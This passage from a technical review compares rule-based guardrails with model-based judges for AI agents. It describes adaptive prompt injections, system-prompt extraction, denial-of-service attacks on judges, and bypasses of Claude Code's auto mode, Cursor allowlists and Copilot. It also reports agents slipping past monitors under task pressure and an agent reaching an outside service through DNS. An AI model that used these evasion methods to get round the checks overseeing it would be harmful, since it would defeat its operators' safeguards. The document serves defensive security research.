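The permitted order gave little protection once the attacker could probe for it, because an attacker can usually follow that order and still achieve the goal. A guard on arguments, such as an email's recipient, forces the attacker to choose between passing the check and achieving the goal. An email to `billing@shop.example` would pass Praetor's guard but would be useless to Hale.

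Dang explains the 0.8% result differently. Praetor's string guard accepts anything within a certain distance, or radius, of the average harmless string. According to Dang, the 10% of traces that the attacker lacked moved this average by more than the radius for 85% of the string arguments. That is impossible for the guard as Dang defines it, because the radius is large enough to cover every harmless string and therefore the average of any subset of them. The 85% figure may refer to the attacker's own, smaller estimate of the radius. Even an attacker who knew the average exactly would still need a harmful string close to it.

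Such strings may not be hard to find when the guard is loose. Dang used an automatic tool to replace words with synonyms in 500 test strings, and the guard accepted 18% of the results. Changing the model that compares meanings reduced this only to 16.5%. The rate fell to 0.4% when the guard had a complete list of sensitive arguments that must match an earlier value exactly, but it stayed at 18% if the list left out the argument under attack. It isn't clear how many of the accepted strings would have done any harm.

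Exact matching suits email addresses and file paths, but not the body of an email, which is different every time. Only Praetor's loose guard would therefore check an email that gives the right customer a false refund amount.

Both adaptive results are below the 1.5% success rate of fixed attacks on the same agent. The tests used different goals, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that Dang's attackers were not especially strong. Dang also didn't run adaptive tests on the travel planner or the research agent, where fixed attacks had succeeded much more often.

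### A code filter against 15,000 attacks

A fixed rule never failed in a study of a different problem. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access token, into a chatbot's system prompt. An attacker model then tried to get the chatbot to reveal them, sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and learning from the replies. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

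| Defence | Round in which it gave way |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal the secrets | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| Giving the system prompt priority over the user | 247 |
| Security instructions before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Code that blocks replies containing text from the system prompt | Never |

Most of these defences had looked strong after 25 rounds, so a short test would have been misleading. The code filter, alone or combined with the other defences, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, by Deep and colleagues' count. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so the lower figure may refer to each of the two set-ups.

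The result is partly circular because the filter blocks replies that contain text from the system prompt, and the scoring program detects leaks in the same way. If the chatbot had encoded or reworded a secret, the filter would have let it through and the program would have recorded no leak. The attacker also used these scores to decide which approaches to develop, and they gave it no credit for such leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoding or rewording could get past the filter. They didn't report how often the filter blocked harmless replies. Several of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing.

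The claim that only the filter withstood the attacks also depends on what counts as a failure. When the researchers combined all the other defences without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The highest score among them was 0.1, while revealing even one secret would have scored at least 0.3. By the study's own measure, then, these attacks revealed no secrets, only parts of the instructions or the chatbot's assigned name.

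Some defences failed even though they ran in code. The screening of users' messages, which failed first, included fixed text patterns as well as a language model. It had to anticipate every way of asking for a secret, whereas the output filter only had to recognise a few known strings. The same difference probably applies to rules on tool calls. A developer can write a short, complete list of approved recipients, but can't list every phrase that might persuade an agent to write to somebody else. The study didn't test this on agents, because its chatbot had no tools and the attacker was the user.

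### Attackers that improve with the models

By the autumn of 2026, the leading models resisted most known injections, including ones that human experts had written. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Google DeepMind, tested whether a stronger automated attacker could still get through. The attacker consists of 16 agents in eight teams. The agents try injections, share notes and build on one another's best attempts, with up to 320 tries for each of 100 scenarios.

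With Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most capable models, as the attacker, the results were:

| Model under attack | Broken within 150 tries | Broken within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

The attacker's ability made a large difference. When any of the three Gemini Flash models led the attack instead, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every scenario for 150 tries. A tester using one of those attackers could easily have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was secure.

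The strongest attacker also did better with experience. With no saved strategies and no way to add any, it broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios within 150 tries. When it could save strategies that worked and reuse them in later scenarios, the figure rose to 95%. Many tests treat each case as a fresh start, but a real attacker could use what it learned from one company's agent against another's.

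These attacks test models rather than guardrails, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the separate defences that normally surround Gemini. The attacker's goal was also unusual, since it was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. In their example, an assistant that should be booking a tutoring session instead records somebody's blood pressure. A rule that allowed only the tutoring tools would have blocked this every time, and a judge that knew the request would probably have noticed it too. The researchers chose such goals to test whether a model follows planted instructions at all, separately from whether it recognises danger.

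A smaller test kept the separate defences on. It used harmful goals from AgentDojo, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the agent and GLM-5.3 as the attacker. The attacker succeeded in six of 80 scenarios within 25 tries, compared with two for an earlier open-source attack. The goals, the attacker and the number of tries all differed from the main test, so the lower success rate can't be attributed to the defences alone.

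The main results support the assumption behind guardrails that some injections will take control of even a very good agent. An attacker that has become better at misleading agents may also have become better at misleading judges, since a judge is a language model too. A fixed rule permits the same actions however capable the attacker is, but a more capable attacker can find harmful actions among them more quickly.

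### Making the judge too slow to use

An attacker can delay or stop an agent without winning the judge's approval. Zhou and colleagues did this by planting text that led judges to write extremely long analyses before reaching a verdict. This is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unusable instead of breaking into it. The text resembled the safety checklists that judges normally work through, so the judges treated it as part of their task. These attacks made the analyses 13 to 63 times as long, whereas earlier methods, which tried to distract a model with unrelated puzzles, lengthened them by at most 20%.

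An attacker can slow down a judge without having access to it. The researchers developed their attack text on one open model, and it also worked on models from several other companies. In the worst case, one check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as usual. When several agents shared a judge, an attack on one agent made the others wait about two minutes.

A time limit is the obvious remedy, but the guardrail must then either allow or block an action when the check times out. Zhou and colleagues tested both options with an agent that was given ten shopping tasks on a test website, under a limit of 30 seconds per check. When the guardrail allowed actions after a timeout, ten checks timed out during a single purchase, and the agent submitted the payment without a proper review. When the guardrail blocked them, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks, compared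 with five without an attack. TokenWall also blocks a transfer if its auditor times out, so the same kind of attack could stop legitimate transfers.

Other remedies did little better. A detector trained to find prompt injections rated the planted text as almost certainly harmless. Limiting the length of the judge's answer raises the same question as a time limit. Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable judges are more vulnerable because they follow the false checklist more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In the shopping test, the same text slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6 but slowed DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, by a factor of only 6.9.

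Judges that write short answers seem to be safer. ShieldAgent, one of the judges tested, had learned to give a brief analysis and stop. The researchers could lengthen its answers only by forcing it to continue past its normal stopping point, which an attacker who can only plant text in a document couldn't do. Keeping untrusted text away from the judge also helps. Agent-Sentry's judge has a 20-word limit and no access to retrieved text, so attackers would have little chance to lengthen its answers.

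Structural rules are much less exposed to this attack. Praetor's check is a table lookup that takes about two milliseconds per call, and a false checklist in a ticket doesn't make it take longer. But Dang didn't test denial of service against Praetor, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent could more simply plant an instruction that makes it keep proposing forbidden calls. The guardrail would correctly block each one, but the customer's ticket would still go unanswered.

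## Deployed systems and disclosed bypasses

Claude Code and Google's Chrome browser both leave some decisions to fixed rules, some to a model and some to a person. Anthropic publishes error rates for its classifier, while Google's descriptions of Chrome include none. Security researchers have found ways to bypass both fixed rules and model-based checks in commercial products, including some that the developers' own tests had missed.

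### Who decides what in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code in auto mode first applies the user's rules, which can block a call, allow it or refer it to the user. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with exceptions such as Claude Code's configuration files. The classifier decides nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

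A person decides whether an action runs when a rule requires it or when the classifier has reached its limit on blocked actions. In March 2026, unattended sessions ended at that limit. In the current version the agent keeps working, so it can keep proposing variations of a blocked action. This is a risk even without an attacker. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* cites a September 2026 benchmark in which agents under ordinary pressure to finish a task got past a monitor within three attempts in up to 88% of cases.

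The classifier's rules are in plain English, and customers can add their own. Anthropic distinguishes hard denies, such as the rule against sending private data outside, from soft denies, which cover destructive actions such as overwriting a codebase's history. Nothing the user writes can clear a hard deny, but a user can clear a soft deny by describing the exact action. A general request to "clean up the repo" isn't enough.

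Even a hard deny works only if the model recognises that it applies. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a separate deny rule, which software enforces before the call reaches the classifier. But a deny rule for shell commands matches their text, and Anthropic warns that it can miss the same program started in a different way. A sandbox is a firmer limit because it restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach, however the command is worded.

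The classifier does not check calls that a user's allow rules approve. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to let any code run. Auto mode suspends the broad rules but keeps narrow ones, which Anthropic acknowledges can let a destructive argument through unchecked. Customers can choose to send all shell commands to the classifier instead, with a few exceptions.

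### What Anthropic's error rates measure

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. The second reasons about the actions that the first has flagged, and can release them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported these results:

| Check | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data-theft attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
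| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 such calls would have about a 33% chance of at least one being wrongly blocked, if errors were independent.

Each column comes from a different dataset. The 10,000 harmless calls are real, but they come from Anthropic's employees, whose work may not resemble a customer's. The 1,000 data-theft attempts are generated examples. The overeager actions are real, but there are only 52, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the dataset leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be the hardest for a classifier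 to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated a loosely related request as permission. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the classifier counted this as consent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier seems to be better at recognising harm than at working out what the user has authorised.

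Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. Adding the agent's prose and tool results made it miss more overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

An independent test produced much worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, reports that testers ran auto mode in 128 scenarios that varied how risky an action was and how much it could affect. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority, or 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. Among actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3%. These figures imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier because a fixed rule had already allowed them.

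The testers designed their scenarios to probe the limits of the agent's authority, so 81% isn't an estimate for everyday work. A Claude model labelled the actions, though people checked its labels. Still, the result shows that a classifier's error rate can understate that of the whole system, because the rules in front of the classifier determine which actions reach it.

### Later tests of auto mode

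When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it compared the classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among the usual permission prompts. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

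The testers worked in a temporary environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But real users approve 97% of permission prompts, so they may be no more careful. The test is good evidence against relying on routine human approval but weaker evidence for the classifier, which still let through 116 commands that Anthropic had chosen because they were clearly dangerous.

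Anthropic then looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may do different work. The comparison also leaves out harmful sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, which can help distinguish a routine upload from a leak. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among the test attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

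Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% with auto mode switched off, so almost all of the protection came from the models themselves, and the test could hardly have detected a benefit from the classifier.

The 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. With so few scenarios, up to 5% of similar ones could still be vulnerable. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to auto mode.

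The same test shows more clearly how much an approval system can help when the agent is easier to mislead. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with a permission mode called Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated that mode.

Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

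### Site limits and a separate critic in Chrome

Chrome's agent can click and type on websites where the user is already logged in, so a successful injection on one site could expose data from another. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered text from web pages, so a planted instruction can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the agent plans another, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user.

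Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. A model selects these sites, again without reading untrusted pages, and the browser enforces the restriction. The full design has one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also act. As of December 2025, Google had implemented only the second list, which still kept a hijacked agent away from unrelated sites but could not make a site read-only.

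A few checks use no model. When the agent's model writes a web address, the browser allows it only if it is a known public one, because an invented address could carry private data out. The browser also asks the user before the agent signs in with a saved password or opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks.

For purchases, payments and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" and ask the user to approve or complete the step. These actions can happen on any site, so a list of sites can't identify them all. If a model has to recognise them, the user's protection depends on that model's error rate.

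In a later account, *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) writes more confidently that Chrome requires a person's explicit approval before any high-stakes action, such as finalising a contract or sending a mass email. The basic design is the same, with added controls for businesses. For example, an agent can't open data that the employee using it isn't allowed to see.

Google attacks Chrome with automated tests and uses the attacks' success rate to judge changes to its defences, but neither account gives that rate or reports how often the critic blocks an action the user wanted. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, an outside study, reports that its researchers stole data across sites from ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. They also found that the preconditions for this attack existed in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, provided that an injection succeeded,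 but they did not demonstrate the full attack on those three.

### How permitted commands did forbidden work

Coding agents run so many shell commands that approving each one would be tiresome, so developers let some run without approval, usually because they appear only to read data. In three disclosed cases, attackers could have used such commands to do much more than read data.

In the simplest failure, described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), Claude Code's default list of safe commands was so broad that an agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user. To exploit this, an attacker first had to get malicious text into the material the agent was reading. Anthropic distributed a fix through automatic updates.

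The second case was also in Claude Code, which had an allowlist of commands it treated as read-only and a blocklist of text patterns for arguments that could make those commands dangerous. In *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, RyotaK (2026) reports eight ways around those patterns. Some dangerous options were missing from the blocklist. One program accepted shortened option names, which the pattern for the full name didn't match. In other cases, Claude Code and the program parsed the command differently, so a word that one treated as an argument was treated by the other as a command to run.

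GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) notes that this attack, too, required malicious text in the agent's context. Anthropic replaced the blocklist with an allowlist in version 1.0.93, so an unforeseen argument should now trigger a permission prompt. Current versions of Claude Code also ask for approval when they can't fully parse a command.

The third case shows why checking each command separately can fail. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, let users list the commands that could run without approval. Some commands built into the shell skipped this check, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*. An injection could use them to change environment variables, settings that programs read when they start. A command the user had approved could then run the attacker's code, even though its text had not changed.

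A sequence rule could have addressed that route by withdrawing approval from trusted commands after any change to the environment. That rule wouldn't have been enough, because *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) also describes ways to run code in a single step, even when the user's allowlist was empty. Lisichkin's team reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor released the fix in January 2026. Cursor now asks for approval when its parser can't classify a command, and its new guidelines discourage allowlists.

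Lisichkin goes further and argues that developers should abandon command allowlists and run agents in isolated environments. Isolation would contain many of these attacks, since it doesn't depend on interpreting a command correctly. It does less to prevent harm through channels the agent needs for its work. The ticket agent has to send email, so its sandbox would also let it email Hale unless something checked the recipient.

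These failures count more against some structural rules than others. A shell command is a small program, and a rule has to interpret its text in the same way as the shell and every program it starts. A tool such as `send_email` has a separate field for the recipient, so the rule and the tool are less likely to interpret a call differently. The lesson from Cursor, that an earlier call can change the effect of a later one, applies to any kind of tool.

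### When model-based checks failed

Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions in the material read by Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes an attack that evaded the classifier. A single email could make Copilot send private data to an outsider without the user clicking anything. The attack also got past a safeguard that removed links, so improving the classifier wasn't the only possible remedy.

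Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft finished patching it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The classifier that failed was a model-based filter that looked for suspicious text. It didn't judge whether an action served the user's task, so this wasn't a failure of an intent check.

Auto mode is a closer example. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026. The classifier allowed harmful code to run and, in a few cases, stopped the agent from shutting that code down. The attack worked in three of five runs, and two versions of a variant worked in three of five and four of five. These samples are too small to estimate a general success rate, but they show that the weakness exists.

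Anthropic's classifier reads the agent's earlier calls as well as the current one, so Crosley isn't quite right to blame the bypass on judging actions one at a time. But in its standard form, the classifier doesn't read the results of those calls, so it couldn't inspect the downloaded files that made an ordinary-looking command dangerous.

The attack wasn't among the scenarios that Trajectory Labs tested, so it doesn't contradict the result of zero successes in 720 attempts. It also worked without giving the agent malicious instructions, so there were no injected instructions for a detector to find.

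Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", meaning it didn't treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley, the company described the classifier as a best effort and named isolation and network limits as the real security boundary. Within a week it had made auto mode stricter about several kinds of action, including requests for a cloud machine's own credentials. Anthropic didn't claim in the release notes that these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

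### Failures that don't reach the record

It is hard to compare rules with models by counting reported failures, because a count of entries in the public vulnerability catalogue would tend to make rules look worse. A command that runs without the approval a rule requires is a clear defect, and all three command-list flaws received entries. When a classifier wrongly approves an action, the vendor can call this an expected error. EchoLeak did receive an entry, but Rehberger's attack on auto mode led to no comparable fix.

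Vendors also choose which successes to publish. Anthropic describes three incidents that auto mode prevented inside the company, including an attempt to shut down programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, but gives no comparable list of harmful actions that auto mode allowed. As evidence that the classifier is useful, it also cites a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block. Readers can't tell from this figure how many of the blocks stopped harmful actions and how many interrupted legitimate work.

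Successful attacks may go unnoticed. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, but a company can report only the attacks it detects. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after an agent reached an outside chatbot through the internet's address-lookup system. According to Crosley, OpenAI then searched its records and found other outside connections that the monitor had rated too low. The monitor had sometimes treated an agent's failure to obtain anything useful as a failure to connect.

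## When cheap structural rules are worth having

A structural rule usually takes far less computing time than a judge. But people also have to maintain a check and deal with its false alarms, and either task can cost more than the computing.

### Time and price per call

Dang timed Praetor, the guardrail that learns which sequences of tool calls are permitted, on agents with 10, 100 and 500 tools. The median delay stayed between 2.2 and 2.6 milliseconds. When a call contains text, converting the text into numbers for the argument guards takes about 1.6 milliseconds of that.

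Yuan and colleagues report that their pattern scanner, Aegis, takes a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, with one call in a hundred taking longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Dang measured almost the same median for Aegis with 10 tools, but 65 milliseconds with 500 tools.

| Check | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| AgentTrust's rules | 1.7 ms |
| Praetor | 2.2 to 2.6 ms |
| Aegis | 8 to 65 ms |
| TokenWall, per harmless case | 690 ms |
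| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge | 1,345 ms |

Yuan and colleagues estimate that an agent's model commonly takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the differences among the first three hardly matter. A judge's delay is more noticeable: at the median times, checking 40 calls would add about a tenth of a second with Praetor and 54 seconds with the DeepSeek judge. That judge is a model from December 2024, and Yang's measurement includes network time. TokenWall, which Wang and colleagues tested in 2026, is faster on harmless cases because a small local model decides most of them.

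Some structural rules are slow. Agent-C, which runs a constraint solver and makes the agent rewrite rejected calls, slowed harmless tasks almost as much as a small judge model did.

The price of a judge depends mainly on how much text it reads. Yang simulated 100 sessions of 50 calls each. Sending the judge the whole session every time took a median of about 750,000 tokens per session, or 15,000 per call. Sending only the new text and a summary of the previous verdict reduced the total to about 96,000. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a check would cost about 1.5 cents with the first method and 0.2 cents with the second. However, with the second method, a mistaken verdict can influence the next one.

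To limit the cost of Claude Code's classifier, Anthropic has the first stage write a single token and the second stage reuse almost all of the first stage's processed input. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the classifier's effect on cost and delay as small but gives no figure. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's tokens, so the company bears that cost instead.

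### Upkeep

A judge's running cost grows with the number of calls, while most of a rule's cost comes from writing it and keeping it up to date. Compared with a judge, rules are therefore cheapest for agents that make many calls and whose work seldom changes.

Dang estimates that reviewing new sequences after replacing a fifth of an agent's tools would take 8.75 hours, which costs $525 at $60 an hour. At the illustrative token price, $525 would pay for about 35,000 checks by a judge that rereads the whole session, or about 274,000 by one that reads only the new text. If the agent makes fewer calls between tool changes than the number for the judge it uses, the judge would cost less than the review, leaving aside how well each check works.

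The review is only part of the work. Dang built Praetor's automaton from 500 harmless traces but advises operators to collect about 5,000 before they let it block calls. Operators also have to rebuild every text guard if they change the small model that compares text, even if the agent's work stays the same.

Handwritten rule sets range from a single line to a large library. The rule "Email only addresses on the customer's account" needs little maintenance as long as the account records are accurate. AgentTrust's library grew from 22 rules to 170 over a few releases as Yang extended it to cover cloud services, databases and other tools.

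Judges need upkeep too. Operators have to configure Claude Code's classifier with the domains and services they trust, and Yang had to set AgentTrust's confidence threshold separately for different providers' models.

Both kinds of check can pass doubtful cases to a person, but people's attention is limited. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This suggests that people will object when a question is substantial enough to hold their attention, although plans and prompts differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how often people are asked. Dang proposes having a language model group Praetor's blocked calls for the reviewer, which would save time but would also let the model's mistakes influence what the reviewer approves.

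### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), argued that the false alarm rate is therefore what limits an intrusion detector's performance. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

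```
P(harmful | flagged) = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))
```

Here b is the base rate, the share of all calls that are harmful. The check flags a share r of the harmful calls (its recall) and a share f of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

In an illustrative set of one million calls, 100 are harmful, so b is 0.0001. A rule with 60% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate catches 60 harmful calls and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so 5.7% of its alarms are real. A judge with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate catches 90 and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so 1.8% of its alarms are real. For half of the judge's alarms to be real at the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

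These figures are favorable to the rule. In its developers' test, Aegis flagged 1.2% of harmless calls, or about 12,000 false alarms per million. Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 4,000 per million. A judge can therefore raise fewer false alarms than a rule, especially if the rule matches suspicious text.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for operators. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting before responding. A guardrail has less time to wait, because the first flagged call may send a customer's file to a stranger.

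How much work a false alarm creates depends on what happens next. If a person spends 90 seconds on each alarm, the judge's 5,090 alarms would take 127 hours to review. If the software returns a refusal to the agent instead, the agent may need only one more attempt after most false alarms.

### Three ways to combine a rule and a judge

The same illustrative figures can be applied to an operator who uses both checks. Suppose for now that the checks' errors are independent, so the judge is equally likely to be wrong about a call whether or not the rule was wrong about it.

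If either check can block a call, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%, so the pair catches 96 of the 100 harmful calls. Either check can also block a harmless call, which leads to about 5,994 false alarms. Adding the judge to the rule catches 36 more harmful calls, with about 139 extra false alarms for each.

If the guardrail blocks a call only when the rule and the judge agree, it catches 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of the harmful calls, and false alarms fall to about five. The judge examines only the 1,060 calls that the rule flags, which is fewer than in any other arrangement that uses a judge. But this means it can't catch the 40 harmful calls that the rule misses.

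In the third arrangement, the rules settle the clear cases and the judge checks only the calls they leave undecided. This saves little if the rules can only block calls, because the judge must still check the other 998,940, so the rules also need to clear some calls as safe. If they clear 800,000, including ten harmful ones by mistake, the judge checks the remaining 198,940, catches 27 of the 30 harmful ones among them and raises about 995 false alarms.

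| Arrangement | Harmful calls caught | False alarms | Calls to the judge | Human review at 90 seconds per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 60 | 1,000 | 0 | 27 hours |
| Judge alone | 90 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 127 hours |
| Either may block | 96 | 5,994 | 998,940 | 152 hours |
| Both must agree | 54 | 5 | 1,060 | 1.5 hours |
| Judge sees undecided calls | 87 | 1,995 | 198,940 | 52 hours |

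The last arrangement catches three fewer harmful calls than the judge alone, but it uses the judge about a fifth as often and raises about two-fifths as many false alarms. These figures assume the judge is as accurate on the calls the rules leave undecided as on the rest. The undecided calls are probably harder, so the judge's real error rates on them would be higher. The result also depends heavily on which calls the rules clear, as the independent test of Claude Code showed.

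### Why an attacker makes independence unsafe

If the two checks' errors are not independent, the same error rates allow a wide range of results. If either check can block a call alone, the pair could catch 90 to 100 of the harmful calls. If both must agree to block a call, the pair could catch 50 to 60 and raise between 0 and 1,000 false alarms. The estimate of five false alarms holds only if the judge is no more likely to flag a harmless call when the rule also flags it.

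Two checks can make the same errors even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with paid testers, the classifier allowed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 13.6% of all 1,053. If their errors were independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 it allowed, but they refused only six. The commands the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

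An adaptive attacker can raise the share of attacks that get past both checks by searching for ones that do. In the illustration, that share starts at 4%. If Hale can try 50 versions of an attack, each with an independent 4% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. Hale can then reuse that version. If all 100 harmful calls were copies of it, the same two checks would catch none of them.

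One disguise may also get past both checks. Suppose Hale gets the agent to write a normal summary and then email it with an ordinary subject line. Writing the summary first satisfies a rule on the order of calls and makes the email look more routine to a judge. The two checks would then fail together because they rely on similar signs of normal work.

Checks are less likely to share a weakness if they use different evidence. Anthropic scans tool results for injections before the agent reads them, while its classifier judges the agent's actions without reading those results. An injection has to get past the scanner and then produce a call that the classifier accepts. Using different evidence doesn't guarantee that the checks will fail independently, though. Rehberger's attack on auto mode contained no malicious instructions for a scanner to find.

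The best rule to pair with a judge is one that the attacker can't satisfy without giving up the goal, such as a limit on who may receive an email. Such a rule works whether or not its failures are independent of the judge's.

### What combinations have achieved

Dang's combination of Praetor and Aegis let 0.8% of attacks succeed in structured workflows, compared with 2.2% for Praetor alone and 12.8% for Aegis alone. The improvement is useful but smaller than it would have been if their errors were independent.

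Direct injections show the gap most clearly. They succeeded 86.4% of the time with no guardrail and 2.0% of the time with either system alone, so each system let through about 2.3% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If the two systems' errors were independent, about 0.05% of direct injections would have succeeded against both together, but 0.5% did. The same calculation for all five families of attack gives an average of about 0.23%, less than a third of the observed rate. The attacks were fixed, so nobody had searched for a weakness the systems shared.

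Praetor and Aegis are both structural, so the result doesn't show what a rule and a judge achieve together. Dang also doesn't report how often harmless tasks fail with both systems running, when either one could wrongly block a harmless call.

Yang tested rules together with a judge in AgentTrust's first version, where either could block an action. On 300 actions, the combination missed one dangerous action, compared with seven for the rules alone. But it flagged 12 harmless actions, compared with three for the rules alone and ten for the judge alone, because the two sets of false alarms barely overlapped.

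Nearly half of those 300 actions were dangerous. Few actions in real traffic are, and there the same rise in the false positive rate would add about 67,000 false alarms per million harmless calls. Yang also piloted a narrower arrangement that consulted the judge only when the rules returned a warning or flagged the action for review. It kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the added false alarms. This is the third arrangement from the illustration, and the later version's confidence threshold has a similar purpose.

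Claude Code's classifier resembles the arrangement in which both checks must agree, because it blocks an action only if both of its stages flag it. The second stage removed most of the first stage's false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first had flagged. Both stages use the same model on nearly the same text, so these results measure the value of a second, more careful check more than the value of a different kind of check.

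TokenWall has three layers: fixed rules, a small local judge and a large remote judge. On attacks, the large judge handled 15.9% of cases, and checking averaged 16.9 seconds per case. Without the small judge, the large judge handled 94.3%, and the average rose to 74.7 seconds.

Using a smaller judge made the system slower overall and less secure. The 1.7-billion-parameter model answered in 0.69 seconds, compared with 1.01 seconds for the standard four-billion-parameter model. But it referred 38.6% of cases to the large model, which raised the average time to 37 seconds. It also let 23.1% of attacks succeed, compared with 12.5% for the standard model.

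AgentTrust v2 also saves money by turning some of its judge's verdicts into rules. When Yang simulated this with 30 streams of 1,500 actions, the share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50% to 44%, which saved about one call in eight. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 84% to 85%.

Yang calls this saving a conservative lower bound because more than half of the test actions required judgment, while ordinary traffic would contain more clear cases. That is plausible but untested. The simulation may instead overstate the saving. If the streams drew evenly on the 189 unfamiliar actions, each action came up about eight times per stream, giving a new rule many chances to save a call. The simulation also had no attacker. In a live system, a wrong verdict could become a rule that repeats the mistake without consulting the judge again.

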